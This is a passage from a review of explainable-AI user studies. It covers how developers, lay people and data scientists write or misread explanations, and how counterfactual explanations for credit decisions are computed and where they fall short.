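All these schemes work only if developers can write for people unlike themselves. Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, tested this ability in 124 graduate students taking a course in software engineering and machine learning. Of these students, 63% had done data science in a job, an internship or research, and 51% had similar experience in software engineering.

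The students had to explain a smartphone app that screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The app rates the damage from 0 to 4 using a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Nurses or trained volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and in patients' homes. Each student designed one explanation of the system as a whole and one of an individual result, a task of about eight hours. They had already had lectures, readings and a practical class on explanation methods, with a brief warning that different audiences have different needs.

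The researchers randomly gave each student one of six policies. Three were a single sentence requiring clear, timely and accessible explanations in plain language. The other three added a detailed list of requirements, such as writing any document for untrained users at a reading level suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds. In each group of three, one policy had the stated purpose of preserving people's dignity, one had the stated purpose of helping humans and AI work together, and one had no stated purpose.

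Most students said they were writing for non-technical readers. For the explanation of the individual result, 80% named medical professionals and 45% named patients. Yet 98% used a picture of the eye with highlighted areas, often without explaining how to read it. Most of them made it with Anchors, a method they had practised in class. In their explanations of the whole system, 79% reported Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance.

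The researchers judged only 2% of the explanations clear and accessible to their intended readers. They had hoped for a plain statement of what the rating meant, a warning that it could be wrong and advice on what to do next. One of the few successes compared the app to a helpful friend who sorts pictures. At the other extreme, a student printed a list of the SHAP values for the top row of pixels in the photograph.

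The detailed policy hardly helped. Students who had it were no more likely to write accessibly, even though it specified a reading level. They more often described safeguards and ways to report problems, which the short policy did not mention, but most still left them out. The stated purpose made no significant difference. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the app, although the first sentence of every policy required it.

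The students were also poor judges of their own work. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their language was accessible, and the researchers agreed with two of them. Some students had compared policies with one another, which may have hidden a small effect of the guidance but cannot explain why nearly everyone failed to write accessibly.

The research team judged the students' designs. It had interviewed doctors and patients beforehand but did not show them the designs. The policies also did not specify a format for the explanations. A more specific instruction, such as giving patients several counterfactuals, might have worked better, although a student who pastes in a heatmap without explaining it could just as easily do the same with a counterfactual.

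Abba Omar and colleagues recommend training developers rather than writing longer policies. They want developers to revise their draft explanations for one particular reader at a time and then test them on someone like that reader, much as medical students practise on actors who play patients.

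## Four explanations of a disease-risk model, tested on lay people

People who propose giving lay users counterfactuals assume that these users will understand a counterfactual better than the model itself. Xuan and colleagues tested this assumption and compared counterfactuals with two other abstract forms of explanation. They paid 200 people in the United Kingdom to take part online, and 79% of them had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

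The participants read about a home health service that predicts whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The researchers trained two models on diabetes records. One was a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no tests on measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The other was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, much like the lending formula, and turns the total into a probability. About half the participants saw explanations of the tree, and the rest saw explanations of the regression.

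Using transparent models ruled out faulty explanations. It also allowed the raw model to serve as one of the four forms, because both models are small enough to print in full. Most modern models would be much harder to read, so the comparison, if anything, favored the raw model.

### Statements that nobody could judge

Everyone saw all four forms in random order, each with a different disease and a different patient, so that people could not carry over what they had learned. For each form, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. These are examples from the decision-tree version.

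| Form | What participants saw | Answerable statement | Unanswerable statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | A diagram of the tree | Raising this person's blood pressure to 130 would change the result to high risk (true) | Blood pressure has the most impact on this person's result |
| Feature importance | A bar chart that ranks the inputs for the model as a whole | Insulin affects the prediction for this person and everyone else (false) | Raising someone's BMI and age would raise their predicted risk |
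| Decision surface | A chart of how one person's result varies with glucose and BMI while everything else stays the same | Raising glucose to 135 without changing BMI would change the result to high risk (false) | BMI and glucose influenced this person's result most |
| Counterfactual | A sentence giving a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29 as the smallest change that would lead to a low-risk result | Lowering BMI to 29 without changing glucose would change the result to low risk (false) | BMI and glucose influenced this person's result most |

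People can be tempted to judge a statement true or false even when the importance chart doesn't settle it. A long bar for BMI means that the model relies heavily on BMI, but the bar would be just as long if a high BMI lowered the predicted risk, so the right answer about the direction of the effect is "cannot infer". Most people have heard that a high BMI is unhealthy, however, so some participants may have answered from general knowledge without misreading the chart.

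### What people understood and what they added

| Form | Correct on the answerable statement | Correct on the unanswerable statement | Rated ease, compared with the raw model (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% | +2.3 |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% | +1.8 |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | +1.4 |
| Raw model | 50% | about 27% | – |

The approximate percentages follow from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

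Participants understood counterfactuals barely better than the raw model, although they rated counterfactuals 1.4 points easier. Their scores with both were about what someone would get by ignoring the "cannot infer" option and guessing at random between true and false. They also rated counterfactuals the least detailed of the four forms, 0.4 points below the raw model. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, likewise found that people reported understanding counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations.

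The question may have been harder for people who read the counterfactual. To reject the claim that a lower BMI alone would have been enough, they had to infer from the word "smallest" that the change would not have included glucose if changing BMI alone had worked. Readers of the decision surface only had to find a point on the chart. This difference probably explains some of the 32-point gap between the two forms.

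People were poor at recognising what each form of explanation left out. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, though it was the right answer for four. Doing well on the answerable statements did not make them better at spotting the unanswerable ones.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that comprehension is a "double-edged sword", because people most often over-interpreted the forms they found easiest to read. The results only partly support this. Participants over-interpreted both charts significantly more than the counterfactual. Wording does not explain this difference for the decision surface, because it had the same unanswerable statement as the counterfactual in the decision-tree version. But the raw model was hard to read, and it still misled almost as many people as the charts did, with no statistically significant difference. Making an explanation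 harder to read therefore does not protect against over-interpretation.

Counterfactuals could also have led because participants who were baffled by them chose "cannot infer" and were right by accident. The researchers checked whether unsure participants defaulted to that answer. Less confident participants chose it 1.95 times out of eight, against an average of 1.875. This small difference makes accidental success less likely, but the check pooled all four forms of explanation, so it can't rule this out for counterfactuals in particular.

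Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. On answerable statements, people who were right felt surer than people who were wrong. But on unanswerable statements about the importance chart and the raw model, people who over-interpreted felt surer than those who noticed that the information was missing. For the other two forms of explanation, confidence did not clearly differ between these groups. People also over-interpreted explanations of the decision tree more often than those of the regression. The researchers suspect that a model that looks easy to follow is more likely to mislead.

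The study can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its medium. The two best-understood forms were charts, while the counterfactual was a sentence and the raw model was a diagram or an equation. A counterfactual drawn as a chart might have been understood better. Xuan and colleagues kept each form in its usual medium because using one medium for all of them would have made some worse than the versions people see in practice. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that changes only the medium, like one researchers have run with a cancer-risk calculator.

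The answerable statements also tested different skills. For the importance chart, participants only had to read which inputs the model used, whereas for the raw model they had to trace how a changed measurement would affect one person's result. Each person judged only one answerable statement per form. The percentages are therefore weak evidence for a general ranking of formats, but they show that lay people can struggle with a short counterfactual sentence.

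### Showing or hiding a model's weights

Understanding a model is useful to a decision-maker only if it leads to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, examined this link in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. The participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model:

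price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some people saw these weights beside every prediction, while others saw only the prediction. In most of the experiments, other groups used a model with eight inputs, again with the weights either shown or hidden. The researchers chose flats where the two models' predictions were almost identical, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the presentation.

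In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-input model's weights predicted its output most accurately. People who saw all eight weights made the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model's output did not lead people to use it better. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary flats, so they would have done better by copying it. But people who saw two weights departed from its predictions about as much as people who used the eight-input model with hidden weights.

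The researchers also invented a flat to expose a flaw in the model. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. This is far too high because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there are. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected the price less than people who did not, even though the weights gave them the information needed to notice the flaw.

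Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout. Another possibility was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure already in mind. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who could see the weights may have settled on a high figure when they made that guess.

In the third experiment, people priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer did any harm, which was consistent with both explanations. In the fourth, people did not guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights still corrected the price less, so anchoring on that guess could not be the whole cause. The difference disappeared when a message in red warned participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. That fits distraction, although the researchers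 did not measure attention.

The researchers found the bathroom flaw by reading the model's weights, and they note that it would have been harder to find in a hidden model. Visible weights can therefore help someone looking for faults in a model, even though they can hinder someone pricing a single flat. The experiments covered only one kind of model and one task, and did not compare the weights with a counterfactual or any other abstract explanation.

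### Pairing explanations

If people fill the gaps in an explanation with guesses, designers could try to fill those gaps with a second explanation. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) calls this second explanation complementary.

In the example, a model predicts heart attack risk. A chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to one patient's result, and the patient concludes that lowering cholesterol would be enough to reduce the risk. A counterfactual then shows that slightly lower blood pressure combined with more exercise would change the prediction. By itself, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise had mattered most, but the chart shows that cholesterol did.

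A good partner should add something new, offer a broader or more detailed view, repeat little, and still share enough with the original explanation for the reader to connect them. The proposal expresses part of this as a formula:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

Here H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, and I(X; Y) is its overlap with the first. The gain is greatest when the overlap is zero, but a reader may then be unable to relate the two. A counterfactual and a global importance chart have this problem, because the counterfactual concerns a single person and the chart concerns the whole model. A counterfactual and a set of decision rules overlap too much. The proposal gives no definite way to calculate either quantity and leaves tests with users to future work.

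A later study suggests that showing people two explanations side by side is not enough. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine lay people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw local importance scores, a counterfactual, and curves showing how one applicant's score would change with each input. Seven assumed the inputs named in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine tried to judge importance from the curves, which do not show it.

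The interviewers then showed all three explanations at once, which together contained every correct answer, but this did not reliably correct the misreadings. One person had ranked the inputs by looking at the curves, and when the importance scores seemed to agree, took that as proof that this method worked. Another found the importance scores confusing and kept using only the curves. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, since it never told people what was wrong with their original reading.

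The researchers therefore built a second chatbot that states what the current explanation cannot show, and why, then supplies one that can. They tested it on 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person worked with either importance scores or curves. One group saw only the explanation, another used a chatbot that only stated the limits, and a third used the full version. Nobody could use a chatbot during the final test. The table shows how often people recognised that the explanation could not answer a question.

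| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Limits and a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With importance scores, accuracy also rose on the questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6% without a chatbot to 80.4% with the full version, so the gains did not come from people learning to answer "cannot tell" to everything. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. Practice is less likely to account for the benefit of the second explanation, because the two chatbot groups took almost the same time.

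People who learned only what the importance scores could not show rated the scores as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. Adding the second explanation reversed this drop.

Every group in the experiment that received a second explanation also received a statement of limits, so the evidence that pairing alone fails comes from the nine interviews. The experiment left out counterfactuals, so it is still unknown whether the same treatment would stop people from reading a counterfactual as a list of the most important inputs.

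## How people with technical training read explanations

Lay people often read more into an explanation than it contains. Anyone who proposes detailed explanations for developers assumes that people with technical training want technical detail and will be better at understanding it correctly. Researchers can check the first claim by asking them. The evidence is weaker for the second claim, which has to be checked with a test that has right and wrong answers.

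### Two ways to chart an income model

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well data scientists understand the charts their profession uses. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then planted those problems in 1994 US census data and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

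Each participant used one of two tools. The first displays a generalised additive model (GAM), which resembles the lending formula except that each input contributes through a curve instead of a straight line:

score = starting value + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

The tool plots each of these curves, so its charts are a model-specific representation. The second tool, SHAP, explained a model made of many decision trees. That model is too complicated to read directly, so SHAP's importance charts are an abstract representation. The two models were about equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%).

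Both tools offered a ranking of the inputs for the whole model, a plot for each input, and a breakdown of one person's prediction. The scores on such charts are usually in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a high income, so the charts don't show probabilities directly. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 10% chance to 23% but a 50% chance to 73%.

### Six problems and eleven data scientists

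The researchers watched 11 data scientists explore the data with one of the tools and answer questions about it.

| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | The age of 10% of high earners replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether a model from 1994 would still work | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate kinds of job | 1 of 11 |
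| Redundant inputs | Education recorded twice, once in words and once as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Although any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem, people did well only on the two problems that the questions more or less revealed. On the other four, the group noticed something wrong in 11 out of 44 chances.

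The false ages show that a chart can mislead an expert even when it accurately reflects the model. The model had learned from the altered records that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be rich, and the charts correctly showed a spike at that age. A data scientist should have asked where the spike came from. One participant instead wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong, but the test was bound to agree because it used the same faulty data.

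Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two people distrusted their tool and made little use of it, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

### Reading a chart without knowing what it measures

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some questions only required reading a fact off a chart, such as which input ranked third. People with GAM charts answered these more accurately than people with SHAP charts, and found the work less demanding. This gives some support to showing technical people the model's own parts, but the two tools also draw their charts differently, and one data scientist in the earlier sessions had seemed to find a SHAP chart hard to read by eye.

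Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axis at all, and often mistook the score for the model's prediction.

Some participants saw charts on which the researchers had secretly rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. They had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion and rated it just as ready for use. About two thirds of all survey participants gave the model a high rating for readiness. Participants were good at finding reasons for what they saw. One, who had genuine charts, thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were more likely to inherit assets.

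People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and individuals varied widely. One participant with two months' experience questioned the bump in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw nothing wrong with the rearranged charts.

### Better answers without ready-made charts

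Everyone in these two studies had a tool, so the results could not show whether the charts helped or harmed. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a comparison group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the same census data, with some of the same planted errors.

The comparison group used ordinary programming tools. They could still produce explanations, but had to find or write some of the code themselves, with optional hints. The other groups got GAM charts, SHAP charts, or one of two interactive tools with similar charts and many more options.

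| What people worked with | Number of people | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming tools | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Interactive tool for the GAM | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. People with ready-made explanations scored only slightly higher.

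One question showed a chart of how each input had affected a person's predicted income, with the prediction itself cut off. Participants had to work out the prediction by adding up the positive and negative contributions, which came to a high income. A tempting wrong answer was that the model had predicted a low income because the starting value was strongly negative. The bar for the starting value was easy to see, but the other contributions outweighed it.

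Both interactive tools could also generate counterfactuals, and one question was which change would have turned a low-income prediction into a high one. People who used these tools still scored no better overall than people with static charts. They reported more effort, and some complained that there were too many options.

Kaur and colleagues attribute the results to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. People can reach an answer quickly from a clear chart, so they stop looking. Those who had to read documentation and write code spent longer on the problem. The times in the table fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't vary time or effort independently of the tools, so it can't establish that quick answers caused the errors. Participants also all received the same $25 on completion, so they had no financial reason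 to be careful. A data scientist whose job depended on the model might take more time.

Experience helped people less in the experiment than in the 2020 survey. It made them slightly less likely to fall for the most visually obvious mistake, but it did not stop them from choosing plausible answers over accurate ones. People who felt sure of their answers also tended to be less accurate, whereas in the survey, people who felt sure that they understood the charts tended to read them correctly. The survey questions mostly tested whether people could find a value on a chart, and being good at that may give people false confidence in their ability to work out what the value implies, which the experiment tested.

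### Three robots and a column of numbers

If technical readers misjudge charts that come with a tutorial, they may also be impressed by unexplained numbers. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) investigated this with 96 students taking a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups were young adults with similar levels of education.

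Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that moved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in plain language, another stated only its action, such as "I will move right", and the third showed only numbers.

These numbers were Q-values, which the robots had learned for each possible action in each situation. The robots always took the action with the highest value. The numbers were faithful to how the robots made decisions, but they did not show why one action was better than another. Participants did not know what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. The plain-language reasons were further from the robots' calculations, because a separate language system produced them in the style of a person thinking aloud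 while doing the same task.

Participants ranked the robots on how understandable their explanations were, how confident they felt in the robots' ability, how intelligent and how friendly the robots seemed, and how willing they were to give them a second chance after a failure. Both groups ranked plain-language reasons first overall. The AI students preferred them to the other two forms on all five scales, which suggests that people with technical training don't always want technical formats.

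The groups differed more over the other two robots. The table shows which of these two each group preferred.

| Scale | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Stated action | Stated action |
| Confidence | No clear difference | Stated action |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear difference |
| Friendliness | Stated action | Stated action |
| Second chance | No clear difference | Stated action |

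The students found the numbers harder to understand than the stated actions, yet thought the robot that displayed them was more intelligent. They associated numbers with logic and assumed that an algorithm had produced them, although the same algorithm controlled all three robots. Many also expected the numbers to be useful for debugging. One wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things", and argued that numbers were concrete and objective. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, but even they could not have learned from the numbers why that action had scored highest.

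People without an AI background had faith in numbers for different reasons. Some thought the robot must be intelligent because its numbers confused them. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. Others thought numbers were more precise than words. On the other scales, they preferred the robot that stated its actions, because they could check that it did what it said.

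A first version of the study, *The Who in Explainable AI*, appeared in 2021. It also reported that both groups valued humanlike explanations but disagreed about what made them humanlike.

Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions and did not ask anyone to predict a robot's next move, so the rankings are weak evidence of objective understanding. A developer would also normally have labels for the numbers. Still, the students' comments show that technical training can make people expect more from a technical format than it contains.

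### What machine learning experts ask for

Technical training affects which explanations people want for their own work, though less than the usual division into groups suggests. *XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022) studied automated machine learning (AutoML), software that builds and tunes models with little human help. AutoML produces a pipeline, a series of steps that might fill gaps in the data, rescale the inputs and then make a prediction.

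In one study, 36 people ranked 24 cards by how important the information on each was for trusting an automated machine learning (AutoML) system. Sixteen described themselves as data scientists, eleven as domain experts and nine as AutoML researchers. Nearly everyone ranked the model's performance first. Explanations of its behaviour, including proxy models, came next.

The groups differed significantly on only eight cards. Domain experts cared less about seeing and comparing pipelines, mostly because they lacked the background to interpret them. They cared more about what the data columns meant. AutoML researchers were the most interested in how the software searched for a good pipeline.

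Many participants found it hard to pick a single role, and 55% had more than one kind of expertise. Zöller and colleagues therefore built one tool that let users select what they needed, instead of a separate version for each group.

The same 36 people later compared the finished tool with a basic display. All of them got useful information from the tool, and Zöller and colleagues report that it significantly increased their understanding of the pipelines and of how the software had searched for them. They report this gain for the whole mixed group, so it does not show that technical people benefited most from the technical detail. Everyone also used the two displays in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the gain.

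### Mushroom experts and students

A study in Poland compared technical training with knowledge of the subject. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 39 people about a model that separated edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones with 99.97% accuracy. The three groups were students with strong data analysis skills, students from the social sciences and humanities, and 13 mushroom experts, several of them certified to identify wild mushrooms.

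Everyone saw the same slides, with importance charts, rules and counterfactuals, and thought aloud while reading them. Both groups of students liked the rules, which nobody discarded when rearranging the slides. The technical students rated the explanations fairly understandable, while the other students rated them fairly incomprehensible. Yet the technical students spoke more often of feeling overwhelmed or confused. Most people in all three groups said these were the hardest data charts they had ever seen.

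Skill in reading charts made no significant difference to how well the students interpreted the explanations. Whatever their training, they tended to get stuck on the charts themselves and could not connect them to how the model worked or to real mushrooms.

The mushroom experts made a different mistake. They all said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and they judged the charts by that standard. When a chart conflicted with what they knew, they stopped interpreting it before they had understood it and criticised the data instead. Some talked about mushroom biology rather than look at certain charts at all. Their criticism could help a developer improve the data, but it did not show that they understood the model.

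The ratings measure subjective understanding, and the rest of the comparison relies on the researchers' analysis of what people said. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024) reports that only the students took the practical test, in which they used the explanations to classify three mushrooms. The test therefore cannot show whether the experts would have done better.

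### Few direct comparisons

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies and found that only 34 reported how much their participants knew about AI. Without that information, nobody can tell whether two studies reached different results because their explanations differed or because their participants did.

Some recent comparisons also don't test understanding. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave ten novices and ten experts three kinds of explanation in a no-code machine learning tool. Half of each group saw the explanations one after another, and the other half saw them together. The study was meant to assess the tool's usability and people's satisfaction with the explanations. Each combination of expertise and format had only five people, so the study could reveal only large differences.

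*Mind the Prompt* (2026) examined explanations of task plans that a language model had adapted for AI experts, domain experts or non-experts. Participants had to identify the intended reader, and random guessing would have been right a third of the time. In an example about agriculture, they recognised 90% of the explanations meant for AI experts but only 23.3% of those meant for non-experts. In an example about construction, the figures were 44% and 36.7%. Evidently a language model can, at least in some settings, give an explanation a technical style that people recognise, but recognising that style doesn't show whether an AI expert would understand the plan better.

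*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends repeating existing studies with different groups of people. The disease-risk experiment would be a good candidate. Data scientists could judge the same statements, including those the explanations leave open, and their answers would show whether technical training helps people notice what an explanation omits.

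## Refused credit: telling applicants what would have changed the decision

People who are refused a loan want to know why, whether they can challenge the refusal, and what would get them the loan next time. Few want to study the lender's model. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) named the same three aims for an explanation and argued that a counterfactual could serve them all. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough.

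The idea also suited lenders. Some neural networks at the time had more than ten million parameters, which nobody could usefully describe to an applicant. Lenders wanted to keep their models secret from competitors and from applicants who might game them. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it mentions only facts about the applicant. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to get one after every automated decision, including approvals and decisions that involved a human.

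They called counterfactuals "easily digestible" but did not test them on lay readers. Xuan and colleagues later found that lay people understood a counterfactual only slightly better than they understood the raw model.

### Why this and not that

Research on how people explain things to each other also supports using counterfactuals. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. One of the main findings was that people usually want to know why something happened instead of something else, typically what they expected. Miller calls the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil.

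An explanation can be shorter when the question names a foil, the alternative that was not chosen. Suppose a program labels a picture as a beetle, and someone asks why it did not choose spider. It is enough to answer that the animal has six legs. A full explanation of the label would also have to cover its wings, eyes and so on, because having six legs does not make an animal a beetle. Miller argues that complete explanations demand too much of people and that lay people will find contrastive ones more intuitive.

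A refused applicant's foil, the outcome they compare the refusal with, is usually approval, and a counterfactual describes what separates the two outcomes. But people often don't state the foil. Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may mean "when you approved my sister, who earns the same" or "when you lent to me last year". A counterfactual about income answers neither question. The lender would have to compare the two applicants to answer the first. To answer the second, it would have to say what had changed since last year's loan, which might be the applicant's record or the model.

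Counterfactuals are related to Miller's principles, but more loosely than in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), which treats them as an embodiment of those principles. Miller warns against confusing a counterfactual, which describes a different input, with a foil, which is a different outcome. "We refused you instead of approving you because you missed a payment" contrasts refusal with a foil, approval, but it is a causal explanation. Evidence that people want contrasts therefore does not show that they would be better off with a counterfactual.

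### Finding the nearest approved applicant

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by turning the usual training procedure around. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Here the weights stay fixed, and a computer adjusts one person's data until the output fits a target. It looks for the new data, x′, that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

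In this formula, x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed data, and y′ is the target output. The first part measures how far the model's output is from the target, and the second part, d, measures how far the changed data are from the real data. λ sets how much the first part counts, and the computer keeps raising it and searching again until the output is close enough to the target.

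In the invented lending model, the refused applicant has an income of 30,000, one missed payment and a score of 0.7, and the target is 1.0. In this example the computer may change only income, and every 10,000 adds 1 to the distance. When λ is 1, any rise in income adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty for missing the target, so the best answer is to leave income unchanged. When λ is 10, the best answer is 34,375, which gives a score of 0.875. It is about 37,190 when λ is 100 and about 37,470 when λ is 1,000. As λ grows, the answer approaches 37,500, the income just high enough to reach the target.

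If the computer is also allowed to change the number of missed payments, it has to compare a rise of 7,500 in income with one fewer missed payment. Without a common scale, the units determine which change counts as smaller. The rise counts as 7.5 when income is measured in thousands, which is more than the change of one missed payment, but only 0.75 when income is measured in tens of thousands.

Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how widely its values are spread. To calculate it, one finds the median, works out how far each value is from it, and takes the median of those distances. For incomes of 25,000, 35,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 70,000, the median is 40,000 and the distances are 15,000, 5,000, 0, 10,000 and 30,000, so the MAD is 10,000. The total distance is the sum of the scaled changes, ignoring plus and minus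 signs:

d(x, x′) = (change in income ÷ MAD of income) + (change in missed payments ÷ MAD of missed payments)

Adding up the changes this way tends to produce answers that alter only one or two inputs, and those answers are easier to put into a sentence.

The scaling can still decide what the applicant reads. Here are two lenders that use the same model but have different customers.

| | MAD of income | MAD of missed payments | Distance to an income of 37,500 | Distance to no missed payments | Nearest counterfactual |
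|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 10,000 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | "With an income of 37,500 you would have got the loan" |
| Lender B | 5,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | "With no missed payment you would have got the loan" |

Both sentences are true. They differ because Lender B's customers have more similar incomes, so a rise of 7,500 counts as a bigger change there. If more than half of a lender's customers had never missed a payment, the MAD of missed payments would be zero, so the lender could not divide by it and would have to choose another scale.

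The table also limits missed payments to whole numbers and treats any score of 1.0 or more as meeting the target. Without these adjustments, the formula would give 0.4 of a missed payment, at a distance of 0.6, and a score of 1.2 would miss the target.

Wachter and colleagues got similarly impossible results from data on law students. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and the search looked for changes that would bring the prediction to the average. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the first results included values such as 0.3 and −1.0. The researchers then ran the search separately for each permitted value and kept the closer answer. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the unscaled search still proposed an impossible grade average of 8.4. The search scaled by the MAD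 left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

In the example, the final counterfactuals for both Black students included being white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students, from the same model, did not include race. A counterfactual that leaves out race therefore doesn't show that race had no effect.

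### Offering several counterfactuals

The nearest counterfactual is not always the most useful. Lender B's applicant cannot undo a real missed payment, and Lender A's applicant may not find out that the decision depended on a false record of one. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals. They find these by starting the search from different random points, which can lead to different answers.

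Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the search. Their method, DiCE, looks for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. In the version that *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) sets out, it minimises

average gap from the target + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × diversity

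Diversity is high when the counterfactuals differ a lot from one another. Incomes of 37,500 and 38,000 would score badly as a pair, while a higher income and a clean payment record would score well. On four real datasets, DiCE produced more diverse sets than earlier methods. The applicant still has to pick one, and all of the changes may be impractical.

### From a changed number to something a person can do

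Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that telling applicants which input to change does not tell them what action to take. People can raise their income by finding a new job, asking for a raise or working longer hours. Suppose either $5,000 more in income or six more months in the same job would be enough for a loan. If earning the extra $5,000 would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. But an applicant who needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once needs to know that a higher income would be enough.

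A distance based on other customers' data can't capture any of this. The same change is also harder for some people than for others, and following the advice can harm other parts of a person's life. Someone who is about to change jobs for better health insurance should not stay just because a lender rewards long employment. People also rarely meet a target exactly. A model might give higher scores to applicants who have been in their job for two to four years than to those who have stayed for five, so an applicant who overshoots could end up worse off.

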